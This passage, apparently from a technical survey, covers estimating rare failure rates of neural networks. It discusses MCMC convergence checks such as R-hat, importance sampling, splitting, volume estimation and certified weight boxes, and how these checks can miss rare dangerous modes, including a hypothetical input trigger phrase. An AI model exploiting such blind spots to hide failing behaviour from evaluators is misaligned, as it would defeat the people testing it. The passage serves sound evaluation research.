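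Flat directions break the theorem's assumption that $\rho$ stays above a fixed value as the data grow. Along a direction that leaves the network's function unchanged, only the prior supplies curvature, and its contribution to the average loss shrinks as $1/n$. The bound then grows with $n$ instead of shrinking. In high dimensions, the mixture weights are also extremely sensitive to curvature errors. For a network with 100,000 weights, overestimating one mode's curvature by 1% in every direction, while getting the other's right, distorts the ratio of their masses by a factor of about $10^{216}$.

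The method also has to find every minimum that matters. One copy of each functional mode is enough if the modes have equally many copies, but a search that starts from ordinary training tends to miss the same modes as chains that start there. If the mixture lacks the failing mode, the sampler will almost never propose a network from it, so the correction step will have no samples from that mode to reweight.

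## Checking convergence when failures are rare

Users of MCMC normally run several chains from different starting points and compare them before they trust an average. If the chains settle into different distributions, at least one has not converged. This comparison catches many problems, but it cannot detect a mode that every chain missed, and it may not reveal a small failing mode even when one chain has found that mode.

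### R-hat

The standard comparison is a statistic called R-hat, which has nothing to do with the averaged failure rate $R$ or its estimate. It applies to one number at a time, such as a single weight or the probability that a network gives to one label on one image. Take $M$ chains with $N$ draws each. Let $W$ be the variance of the number within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let $V$ be the variance of the $M$ chain means. Then

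$$\text{R-hat} = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

If all chains sample the same distribution, $V$ shrinks and R-hat approaches 1 as the chains get longer, but $V$ stays large if the chains are stuck in different regions.

For example, suppose three networks from one chain give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on some photograph, and three from another chain give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The variance within each chain is 0.01. The chain means are 0.2 and 0.4, so $V$ is 0.02, and

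$$\text{R-hat} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{0.02}{0.01}} \approx 1.63$$

This is far above 1, although with three draws per chain it is weak evidence.

Before computing R-hat, current software splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that R-hat also detects a chain that is still drifting. For many years the usual advice was to accept values below 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains have converged, and they recommend a limit of 1.01 and at least four chains. They also stress that the starting points should be diverse. This is a problem for samplers that start every chain from a trained network, because agreement between such chains gives little information about regions that training rarely reaches.

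R-hat compares the chains with one another, not with the posterior. If every chain has the same bias, for instance from small-batch gradients, R-hat can be 1 even though the estimated failure rate is wrong.

### What the 2021 run found

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat across their three long HMC chains, both for each weight (weight space) and for each probability that the networks gave to a label on the test data (function space). In function space, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a data set of film reviews. Most weights also had small R-hat values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions over the weights.

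Their R-hat is not quite the one above. They left out the square root and added a small correction for the number of chains:

$$\frac{M+1}{M}\left(\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{V}{W}\right) - \frac{N-1}{MN}$$

For three chains of 240 draws, a value of 1.1 on this scale is about 1.04 on the usual one. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics software Stan, one participant called the limit of 1.1 loose compared with 1.01. It is looser, but on the usual scale the comparison is between about 1.04 and 1.01.

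The same participant noted that chains this short would produce some large R-hat values by chance even after convergence. In a rough calculation, practically none of the CIFAR-10 probabilities would have an R-hat above 1.1 if the draws were independent. But if each probability had an effective sample size of only about 30 per chain, around 9% would exceed 1.1 even with all three chains sampling the same distribution. So the observed 9% could come from chains stuck in different regions, or from chains that sample the same distribution but have few effective draws.

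The 91% below the limit do not all show close agreement either. R-hat divides by the variation within the chains, so it can stay low despite large differences between chains if each chain varies a lot. On some CIFAR-10 images, Izmailov and colleagues saw a single chain's probability for the true label swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1. If a chain spends half its time at each extreme, the within-chain variance $W$ is 0.25. The chains' average probabilities could then have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points while R-hat stayed at or below 1.1.

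### Weight space or function space

Izmailov and colleagues trust the function-space result more, which showed no evidence of a failure to mix. They "care mostly about mixing in function space" because people use a network's predictions, not its weights.

Critics reply that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so a function's share of it depends on how many weight settings produce that function. In their view, chains could move quickly between basins and mix well in predictions, yet still spend too much time in small basins and too little in large ones. They see the large R-hat values for some weights as a sign of this. They also argue that correct Bayesian averaging should generalise at least as well as ordinary training, so the run's worse generalisation suggests that the sampler went wrong.

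Large R-hat values for weights are weak evidence of poor convergence by themselves, because symmetry alone can produce them. For example, in a network with a single tanh unit, the incoming weight might stay near 2 in one chain and near −2 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. If the outgoing weight also has opposite signs in the two chains, they sample the same functions, yet R-hat for the incoming weight is about 28.

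R-hat can also be close to 1 when the chains compute different functions. Suppose the unit's incoming weights stay near 2 in one chain and near 3 in the other, and the sampler reverses the signs of all the unit's weights at random after every step, which is valid because it leaves the posterior unchanged. Both chains' weights then average zero, and R-hat is close to 1. Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the 2021 paper, similarly said in the Stan discussion that random reorderings of the hidden units would easily make R-hat in weight space misleadingly low, and called R-hat "just a screen".

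To estimate $R$, the chains do not have to mix over all of weight space, because networks that compute the same function have the same failure rate even if their weights differ. Izmailov and colleagues have the stronger argument here. But the chains must still produce functions in the right proportions, and a function includes the network's behaviour on every input, not only on the test images. Suppose the posterior contains a good group and a failing group of networks that make identical predictions on all 10,000 test images and differ only on rare inputs. One chain could spend 1% of its time in the failing group and another 50%, and every R-hat computed from the test predictions would still be close to 1. The critics are therefore right that these R-hats can miss poor mixing, and this is the point in the dispute that matters most for rare failures.

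Their suggested mechanism is less convincing. HMC's accept-or-reject test preserves the posterior, so a chain that jumped often between all the basins would, in the long run, spend the right amount of time in each. Chains are more likely to spend the wrong share of time in each basin when they jump too rarely. Hoffman likewise attributes the weight-space result to HMC failing to find paths between basins. He adds that R-hat in function space would have been fine if relabelled units had been the only obstacle, but it was not quite fine. He was still not sure that anyone had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width neural network.

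The argument from generalisation has a faulty premise. HMC was about six percentage points more accurate than a single ordinary network on the standard CIFAR-10 test images, and it also beat ordinary training on the film reviews. It lost its advantage only on deliberately corrupted images. These come from a different distribution than the training data, so even a correct Bayesian average isn't guaranteed to do better on them.

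None of this shows that the run covered the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that there may always be regions their method cannot discover, and that these regions could contain most of the posterior mass.

### When failures are missing from some or all chains

A more direct check is to compute R-hat for the failure itself, scoring each drawn network 1 if it belongs to some dangerous kind and 0 otherwise. If no chain contains a dangerous network, every score is 0, so $V$ and $W$ are both zero and R-hat is zero divided by zero. Software needs a convention for this case. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (Brown, 2026) counts R-hat as infinite when the chains do not vary. That is cautious, but it gives the same result whether the posterior has no dangerous networks or has some that the chains missed.

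R-hat can also pass when the chains plainly disagree. Suppose exactly one of the chains contains dangerous networks, spread evenly through it, and they make up a share $p$ of its draws. For long chains the formula reduces to

$$\text{R-hat} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}$$

however many chains there are. If one of four chains puts the share at 1% and the other three put it at zero, R-hat is 1.005, well inside the strict limit of 1.01. The lone chain has to reach a share of about 2% before the check fails. Cutting the chains in half barely changes this. The reason is that a rare 1 among many 0s has a large variance relative to its mean, so the gap between 0% and 1% looks small beside the variation within the chain that has the failures.

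Vehtari and colleagues designed an improved R-hat partly because the older version is a poor check on tails and rare events. In one of their tests, they ran four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one chain a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. The older R-hat did not detect the problem because it compares only the chain means, which were equal. In another test, the target distribution had infinite variance and one chain was shifted relative to the others, and the older R-hat did not detect the shift either.

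Their remedy combines rank-normalising and folding. Rank-normalising pools all the draws, replaces each value with its rank, and maps the ranks onto a bell curve, so that a few enormous values can't dominate the calculation. Folding replaces each value with its distance from the median, so that a difference in spread shows up as a difference in means. The new version takes the larger of the R-hats computed with and without folding, and it detected both problems.

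Ranking and folding the draws before computing R-hat does not help with a yes-or-no quantity. Ranking a list of 0s and 1s gives only two distinct values, and R-hat does not depend on what those values are. If most draws are 0, the median is also 0, so folding, which replaces each draw with its absolute distance from the median, leaves the draws unchanged.

Rank-normalising the failure rate $r(w)$ can make R-hat even less sensitive to bad networks. In the earlier example, 1% of the networks in the posterior fail once in a hundred inputs and the rest once in a million. If only one of four chains contains any bad networks, and they make up 1% of that chain, R-hat for the raw failure rates is 1.005. If the good networks differ slightly in failure rate, so that they can be ranked, the rank-normalised value is about 1.0001 before sampling noise. Ranking puts the bad networks at the top but discards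 how much more often they fail, although they account for almost all of $R$.

Tail effective sample size is usually defined as the smaller of the effective sample sizes for the 5% and 95% quantiles. It is a good check on a 90% interval, but a failing group that makes up 0.1% of the posterior lies far beyond the 95% quantile. A user can compute the effective sample size for the 99.9% quantile instead, but on average, fewer than one of 720 sampled networks will lie beyond that quantile. And if the chains missed the failing group, the sample's 99.9% quantile describes only the good networks.

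Vehtari and colleagues note that when modes are well separated, an effective sample size computed across several chains is close to the number of distinct modes found. This helps guard against trusting thousands of draws from a few stuck chains, but the measure misses any modes that no chain has reached.

*On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) presents cases in which even the rank-normalised version fails. Its alternative computes R-hat for every threshold, using only whether each draw lies below that threshold, and takes the largest value. Applied to $r(w)$, this would be an improvement because it would include the threshold that separates good networks from bad ones. But the recommended limit is 1.02. By the formula above, if only one chain contained bad networks, they could make up as much as 3.9% of its draws and the draws would still pass the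 check.

When no failures have been sampled, it is better to track a quantity that varies even among safe networks, such as the log probability that each network assigns to the dangerous output. R-hat is then well defined, and disagreement between chains reveals poor convergence before any failure is sampled. This works if networks become dangerous gradually, but it doesn't detect a separate mode whose networks are unlike any in the sample.

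### Passing the checks with a region missing

Brown proves that convergence checks can approve an inaccurate simulation. His result concerns a simple kind of MCMC in which every proposal comes from one fixed distribution $Q$, regardless of where the chain is. People often use this method to correct the output of an approximate sampler, and a chain that takes its proposals from a mixture of Laplace approximations is an example. Let $B$ be a region with posterior probability $\Pi(B)$, and let $Q(B)$ be the chance that a single proposal falls in it. A chain of $T$ draws that starts with a draw from $Q$ misses $B$ altogether with probability at least $(1 - Q(B))^T$. When it does, its estimate of $B$'s share is zero, so the expected error of that estimate is at least

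$$\Pi(B)\,(1 - Q(B))^T$$

Suppose $B$ contains 10% of the posterior probability, but only one proposal in a million lands there. A chain of 10,000 draws then has a 99% chance of never entering $B$. If $Q$ matches the posterior well everywhere else, the chain accepts nearly every proposal and successive draws are almost independent. Four such chains would have an R-hat close to 1 and a high effective sample size, even though all four would probably miss $B$.

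Brown also shows that in high dimensions, under conditions on how the ratio of posterior to proposal density varies, the chain needs roughly $e^{H}$ draws. Here $H$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the posterior is from $Q$. When $H$ is 20, the chain needs several hundred million draws.

Brown's formula does not apply directly to HMC, since HMC does not propose from a fixed distribution. HMC still has the same underlying problem, because no statistic computed from the draws can depend on a region that none of them reached.

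### Good predictions from unconverged chains

*Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, by Papamarkou and colleagues, shows that chains can predict well without having converged. Good predictions therefore can't replace a convergence check, even though convergence is hard to establish. Papamarkou and colleagues fitted networks with between 9 and 29 weights to four small data sets and ran ten chains of 110,000 steps each. They checked convergence with a version of R-hat that covers all the weights at once. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy averaged over the ten chains.

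| Task | Sampler | R-hat | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin species | HMC | 1.61 | 100% |
| Hawk species | HMC | 1.44 | 98.0% |
| Diabetes | HMC | 1.0001 | 80.4% |
| Noisy XOR (an artificial two-class problem) | Random-walk MCMC | 1.21 | 75.9% |
| Noisy XOR | Ten chains that exchange states | 2.29 | 87.6% |

The sampler with the worse R-hat gave better predictions on the artificial problem. Papamarkou and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions are a realistic goal even when exact sampling of the weights is unrealistic.

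This is encouraging for average predictions, but much less so for rare failures. The penguin test set had 110 birds, and by the zero-failure bound, 110 correct answers only show that the error rate on such birds is below 2.7%. The accuracy was also measured on each chain's averaged prediction, so a few bad networks within a chain would not affect it.

Sommer and colleagues go further and argue that a check should not penalise differences between chains at all. In their experiments on small regression networks, chains that together gave well-calibrated predictions still differed considerably in function space. They see these differences as desirable because visiting different modes improves the combined prediction. They propose checking each chain separately: split it into four pieces, compute R-hat across them, and track how the chain's predictive score changes as draws accumulate. They also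 advise checking each layer separately. Weights in the later layers vary more within a chain, which lowers their R-hat, so an average over the whole network can look converged when the early layers are not.

These checks show whether a chain has settled. But differences between chains are the main visible sign that they may be sampling the modes in the wrong proportions, and a diagnostic designed to allow those differences would not flag this problem.

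A worse approximation to the posterior can even get a higher predictive score. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten approximate methods with long HMC runs on problems small enough to plot. (This is not the Yao who wrote the stacking paper.) In one problem, a network with 50 hidden units had to learn a smooth curve from noisy points between −4 and 4, with none between −1 and 1. Probabilistic backpropagation, one of the approximations, gave the same average curve as HMC but far too little uncertainty. Its average log-likelihood on the test data was −0.25, compared with −0.42 for HMC. It scored higher because the true curve happened to lie where it had wrongly concentrated its probability.

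The other common scores, such as average error and the share of test points inside the predicted intervals, have the same weakness. Yao and her colleagues found the scores more informative but still unreliable on a second problem, where the prior suited the data. On that problem, stochastic-gradient HMC had a slightly better log-likelihood than the HMC reference.

Underestimating the posterior uncertainty could make an estimate of rare failures far too low. Suppose a network fails when its output exceeds a fixed threshold, three posterior standard deviations above the mean. Halving the standard deviation would lower the estimated share of failing networks from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in a billion.

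### Tests against a known answer

Yao and her colleagues treated HMC samples as the truth after checking that the chains had mixed, so their reference depends on the same kind of diagnostics. A stronger test uses a posterior whose answer can be calculated rather than taken from another sampler.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, constructed such a case. They let the inner layers of a network take only a finite number of settings, each with a known prior probability $\rho_j$, and gave the weights of the last layer an ordinary bell-curve prior. Once the inner weights are fixed, the network is a linear regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer, which has an exact solution. The posterior distribution of the network's output at a new input $x$ is then a mixture of bell curves, one for each inner setting, with weights

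$$c_j = \frac{\rho_j L_j}{\sum_k \rho_k L_k}$$

Here $L_j$ is the probability of the training outputs given inner setting $j$, averaged over the last layer's weights. If failure means an output above some limit $\ell$, the failing share is also exact:

$$q(x) = \sum_j c_j\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j - \ell}{s_j}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of bell curve $j$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The sum has no sampling error, so it is accurate even if $q(x)$ is one in a billion.

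Fisher and Marzouk used 200,000 random inner settings to study how many matter. In some of their networks with ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings had a weight above one in a million. In larger networks with about as many training examples as hidden units, often only one did. They also constructed 1,000 settings to fit the training data equally well, and these could still make clearly different predictions at new inputs. The data cannot change the odds between such settings, so their shares come entirely from the prior. Likewise, if a group of dangerous networks fit the training data as well as the safe ones, the prior alone would determine the odds between the two groups.

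HMC cannot move between isolated points, so testing it on this posterior requires replacing each inner setting with a narrow bell curve. This changes the exact answer only slightly. A sampler's estimate of $q(x)$ can then be compared with the sum. The result applies only to the constructed prior. Fisher and Marzouk caution that under a continuous prior, settings they did not include might dominate or fill the gaps between the modes.

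A simpler test is to plant a failing region of known size in an artificial posterior. Suppose 99.9% of the probability lies in one Gaussian mode and 0.1% in another of the same width. Networks in the smaller mode fail on one input in ten, and the others never fail, so $R$ is exactly 1 in 10,000. The tester can then move the modes apart to see at what distance the sampler stops finding the smaller one. In HMC, the random push must give the particle enough energy to cross the barrier between the modes, which sets a rough upper limit on how often it can cross.

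| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Chance per iteration of enough energy to reach the failing mode | Expected crossings in 10,000 iterations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 1 in 3,000 | 3 |
| 8 | about 1 in 70,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | about 1 in 5 million | 0.002 |

At a distance of 10, chains that start in the main mode will almost certainly stay there for the whole run. They sample a bell curve, which HMC does very well, so R-hat and every effective sample size look excellent even though the estimate of $R$ is zero. A chain that starts in the failing mode will typically need more than 5,000 iterations to leave it, and will overestimate $R$ if the run is short.

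The failing region can also lie in the tail of a single bell curve. If a biased sampler makes the curve too wide by the same amount in every chain, R-hat cannot detect the error, but comparing the estimated failure rate with the known tail probability can.

A sampler that fails these tests should not be trusted with a real network. Passing them is weaker evidence that the sampler will work on one, because the barriers in a real posterior may be higher, or may be narrow passages instead of hills.

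One test can be run on the real posterior because its correct answer is known. Hoffman points out that all the weights in a layer must have the same posterior distribution, since reordering the units changes nothing. Strictly, this holds only for weights that play the same role in different units. In a layer of 16 units that all feed one output, each unit therefore has a 1/16 probability of having the largest outgoing weight. The probability that units 1, 2 and 3 have the largest, second largest and third largest is $1/(16 \times 15 \times 14)$, or 1 in 3,360. A user can compare these probabilities with how often the events occur in the chains. Chains that never change the order of their units will fail the test, but their estimate of $R$ may still be right. If a sampler produces the rare orderings at the correct rate without deliberately shuffling the units, it must be moving long distances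 in weight space, which is better evidence of wide exploration than agreement on the test images.

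## Sampling methods aimed at rare failures

Ordinary sampling draws networks and inputs in their natural proportions, so nearly all the samples are cases without a failure. Rare-event methods, mainly importance sampling and splitting, make failures more common in the sample and then correct the estimate for this. Both can look for rare inputs or rare networks, but inputs are easier because sampling them from $D$ is exact and takes little compute, while new networks have to come from a Markov chain that may not have converged.

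### Importance sampling

Suppose we want the failure rate of one network on inputs with density $p(x)$. Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different density, $g(x)$, that produces failures more often, and multiplies each result by $p(x)/g(x)$:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F(w,x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{g(x_j)}, \qquad x_j \sim g$$

If $g$ makes some kind of input 1,000 times more common than it is under $p$, each such input is counted with a factor of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average as long as $g$ can produce every failing input. Statisticians call the ratio $p/g$ an importance weight, but "correction factor" avoids confusion with the network's weights.

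In one dimension, these methods can need far fewer draws than direct sampling. Suppose a network fails when a single normally distributed input is more than five standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Measuring that rate to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 350 million draws. If we instead draw from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on the threshold, half the draws are failures, and about 570 draws give the same accuracy.

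The ideal $g$ would be the original distribution restricted to failures. Every correction factor would then equal the failure rate, so a single draw would be enough to find it. But calculating the factor requires already knowing the failure rate, so in practice people use a $g$ they hope is close to the ideal.

In high dimensions, it is very hard to make $g$ close to $p$. Suppose $p$ is a bell curve in $d$ independent dimensions and $g$ is the same curve but 10% wider in each dimension. The mean square of the correction factor is then about $1.0154^d$, which is roughly the number of draws from $g$ needed to match one draw from $p$.

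| Dimensions | Draws from $g$ worth one direct draw |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4 million |
| 10,000 | $10^{66}$ |

With 1,000 dimensions, a typical draw has a correction factor of about 1/16,000, although the factors average exactly 1. About one draw in 10,000 has a factor above 1,000, and these draws supply two thirds of the average. A sample of 1,000 draws will probably contain none of them. Its estimate will then be far too low, and its estimated standard error will be too small to reveal the problem. A proposal of this quality is hopeless for a network with 100,000 weights, so importance sampling over whole networks needs a proposal that matches the posterior almost perfectly in nearly every direction.

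### Splitting

Splitting avoids the huge correction factors by approaching the failure in stages. It needs a score $s$ that rises as a case gets closer to failure and reaches some value $\tau$ exactly when the case fails. For a classifier, the score could be the raw output for the wrong label minus the highest raw output for any other label, with $\tau = 0$. The usual procedure for inputs is:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the original distribution and compute their scores.
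2. Set a threshold $L_1$ that, say, a tenth of the inputs exceed.
3. Discard the inputs below the threshold and copy the survivors until there are $N$ again.
4. Move each copy with some steps of MCMC. The chain targets the original distribution restricted to scores above $L_1$, so it rejects any move that falls below the threshold.
5. Set a higher threshold from the new scores and repeat until the threshold reaches $\tau$.

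The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage, because

$$P(s \geq \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1})$$

where $L_0$ is minus infinity and $L_K = \tau$.

For example, five levels with a survival probability of 0.1 each lead to a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 independent samples per level, each measured share has a squared relative error of $0.9/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. The relative error of the product is

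$$\sqrt{1.009^5 - 1} \approx 21\%$$

Splitting reaches this accuracy with 5,000 samples, while direct sampling would need about 2.2 million. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a failure rate of one in a billion, splitting with nine levels and 9,000 samples gives an error of 29%, and direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples to match that.

These figures assume that the samples at each level are independent, but the copies made in step 3 are not independent until MCMC has moved them apart. If each copy needs 20 steps to become nearly independent of its source, the five-level example requires about 81,000 evaluations, a twenty-seventh as many as direct sampling. If the chain moves too little, so that 1,000 copies are equivalent to only 100 independent samples, the error rises to about 65%.

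Splitting also assumes that rising scores lead to the failure. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger phrase that always makes the network fail, but an ordinary input's score doesn't depend on how close it is to containing the phrase. A starting sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of including no trigger. The later stages then move towards ordinary inputs with unusually high scores, and unless an MCMC move happens to produce the phrase, the estimate is zero or close to it. In the other 10% of runs, the sample usually includes one input with the trigger, and the estimate is about 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The estimate is still right on average over many runs, but it is no better than one from 1,000 direct draws.

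Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a chosen output, so both importance sampling and splitting would estimate that output's probability as zero. Yet treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of about 1 in $2^{256}$.

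### Rare networks

One can run the same stages on the posterior to look for rare networks. The score might be the log probability a network gives the dangerous output, averaged over some test inputs. If 1 part in 10,000 of the posterior is dangerous, four levels of 1,000 networks give a relative error of 19%. Direct sampling would need 274,000 draws for the same error. At one HMC sample an hour, the four levels would take about 167 days of computing, and the direct draws would take about 31 years.

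This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the sampler at each level explores the posterior above the threshold as thoroughly as an ordinary chain explores the whole posterior. If the dangerous networks lie in a separate mode, copies of safe networks will only spread through the high-scoring parts of the safe modes. Splitting can therefore speed up the search for a dangerous tail connected to the main mass, but it helps little in finding an isolated mode that the starting networks missed.

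Another way to deal with rare networks is to start from one and estimate how much of weight space behaves like it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, do this for networks in general, not specifically for dangerous ones. They define the neighbourhood of a trained network, the anchor, by moving away from it in a straight line until the outputs change by more than a set limit. This limit is usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The local volume is the probability that randomly initialized weights fall inside this neighbourhood.

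Ignoring the bell-curve density of the initial weights, the calculation is one of plain volume. If $\ell(u)$ is the distance to the edge in direction $u$, then

$$\text{volume} = C_d\; \mathbb{E}_u\left[\ell(u)^d\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $C_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Scherlis and Belrose draw random directions, find each distance by repeatedly halving an interval, and average. The power $d$ causes the same trouble as the correction factors did. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% further away counts $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much. The average is then almost equal to its largest term, and they found this even in a network with 4,810 weights and 3,000 sampled directions.

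Random directions also tend to miss the long axes of the neighbourhood. Consider a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with radius 1 in half its dimensions and radius 10 in the rest. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 3.16, the geometric mean of its radii. In a typical random direction, the edge is only 1.41 from the centre because the short axes limit the distance, so a volume estimate based on such directions is too small by a factor of about $10^{350}$.

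To correct this, Scherlis and Belrose use importance sampling with a preconditioner, a matrix that stretches the random directions towards those in which the network's behaviour changes slowly. They divide out the stretching afterwards, so the estimator remains unbiased. If the region were an ellipsoid and the matrix matched it perfectly, every direction would give the exact volume.

On the smallest network, a preconditioner built from the full matrix of curvatures surprisingly gave nearly the same results as no preconditioner. Using only the diagonal of that matrix worked much better, as did approximating the diagonal with the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already computes during training. On an image classifier with 3.4 million weights and on Pythia 31M, a small language model, the Adam version raised the estimates and reduced their spread. The increase was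 several standard deviations of the unpreconditioned samples, so drawing more random directions was very unlikely to have achieved it.

Higher estimates are more accurate here because large overestimates are very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$. The final estimate for Pythia 31M was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

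In principle, we could use such volumes to estimate the posterior share of a known failing network's neighbourhood. If that neighbourhood and a safe one fit the training data equally well, the ratio of their volumes is the ratio of their posterior masses. Some evidence suggests that bad networks occupy less space. When Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting the training data, it ended up with a smaller volume than a normally trained one. But distinguishing a share of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 requires the exponent to be right to within one, and a 1% error in Pythia's exponent is 3.6 million. Lower bounds on two volumes also don't bound their ratio.

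### Adding up weight boxes proved safe

A proof that a whole region of weight space is safe rules out bad networks that sampling could miss. Wicker and colleagues use such proofs to compute lower bounds on probabilistic safety. Even for one fixed network, checking exactly whether every input in the set $T$ gives a safe output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Wicker and colleagues therefore settle for regions that they can prove safe with little computation.

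They draw a network from the posterior and put a box around its weights, allowing each weight to vary within an interval. Then, layer by layer, they compute the lowest and highest values each unit could take for any weights in the box and any input in $T$. If the resulting range of outputs is entirely safe, every network in the box is safe. A variant replaces the constant limits with sloping lines, which follow the network's behaviour more closely but take more computation.

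After collecting $M$ safe boxes that do not overlap, they add up the posterior mass of the boxes. For an approximate posterior that gives each weight $j$ an independent bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, this gives

$$P_{\text{safe}} \;\geq\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

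where box $i$ lets weight $j$ vary from $a_{ij}$ to $b_{ij}$. As before, one minus the bound is an upper limit on $R$ if all inputs come from $T$.

The bound is loose for large networks because it is a product over weights. The table shows how wide a single box centred on the mean must be to contain a given share of the posterior.

| Number of weights | Mass of a box reaching 3 standard deviations each way | Reach needed for 50% of the mass | Reach needed for 99.99% |
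|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-117}$ | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 1 million | $10^{-1{,}174}$ | 5.0 | 6.5 |

For a network with a million weights, boxes that extend three standard deviations in each weight give a lower bound of practically zero on the probability of safety, even if the posterior is perfectly safe. Adding thousands of such boxes makes no difference. A useful bound requires boxes that extend about five standard deviations in every weight, and the proof has to cover their corners, where all the weights are extreme at once. For a unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, a corner can shift the sum by 5,000 times the standard deviation of one weight, but the sum's standard deviation under the posterior is only about 32 times that of one weight. The proof may therefore fail because of networks that the posterior would essentially never produce.

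Wicker and colleagues can still get useful bounds for networks with millions of weights if the approximate posterior is narrow enough that the outputs hardly vary even across a wide box. The certificate then depends on the true posterior being that narrow. If the true posterior is wider or has another mode, the certificate doesn't cover the networks that the approximation leaves out. Wicker and colleagues note that the method extends to HMC, but the user then has to estimate the mass of the boxes by sampling. The proof that a given box is safe still holds, but its estimated probability has sampling error.

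Proving that $R$ is at most 1 in 10,000 is even harder, because the safe boxes must contain at least 99.99% of the mass. A lower bound of 95% on that mass would be impressive as a proof of robustness, but it would only show that $R$ is at most 5%.

### Rare inputs for one fixed network

When the network is fixed, only the input varies, so there is no need to sample weights from a posterior. Stefan Webb and colleagues used splitting to estimate failure rates in this setting in 2019. According to Parulekar and Liu, Webb's team worked with image classifiers and moved the images by a random walk. This suits images because one can change a pixel slightly and check whether the score rises.

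Aman Sinha and colleagues developed neural bridge sampling in 2020 to test self-driving systems in simulation. It replaces the hard thresholds with weights that favor cases close to failure a little more at each stage. It moves the cases with gradient-based MCMC and estimates the ratio of probabilities between consecutive stages.

Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Wu and Hilton built a benchmark for this case from three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and counted a failure when the model ranked a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. To get the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then limited each estimation method to roughly 65,536 runs, in which direct sampling would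 usually find no failures.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. The simpler one keeps the positions in the text independent but makes some tokens more likely than before:

$$g_i(x_i) \;\propto\; p_i(x_i)\,\exp\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

Here $s_i(x_i)$ is the average effect on the target token's score of putting token $x_i$ at position $i$, estimated from the model's gradients. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly to favour tokens that raise this score. The other method uses the target token's score for the whole text in the exponent, so it can favour combinations of tokens, such as the last two being equal, but it needs MCMC to sample from its distribution.

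Their other methods, which they call activation extrapolation, estimate the failure rate without looking for failing inputs. One of them records the model's internal activations just before the output on 65,536 inputs and splits each set into a part along one important direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target. This is accurate only if the parts and the remainders are independent. Wu and Hilton found that using many more inputs improved the method only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem. A cruder method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

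To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the loss $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, where $p$ is the true rate and $\hat p$ is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. The table shows the average loss over the eight kinds of text.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
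| Bell curve fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling with MCMC | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and the version with MCMC did best on the two larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Results varied greatly between kinds of text. On the four-layer model, the MCMC version's loss was 0.55 for prompts that set up a simple pattern but 2.08 for hexadecimal strings, which is not much better than guessing.

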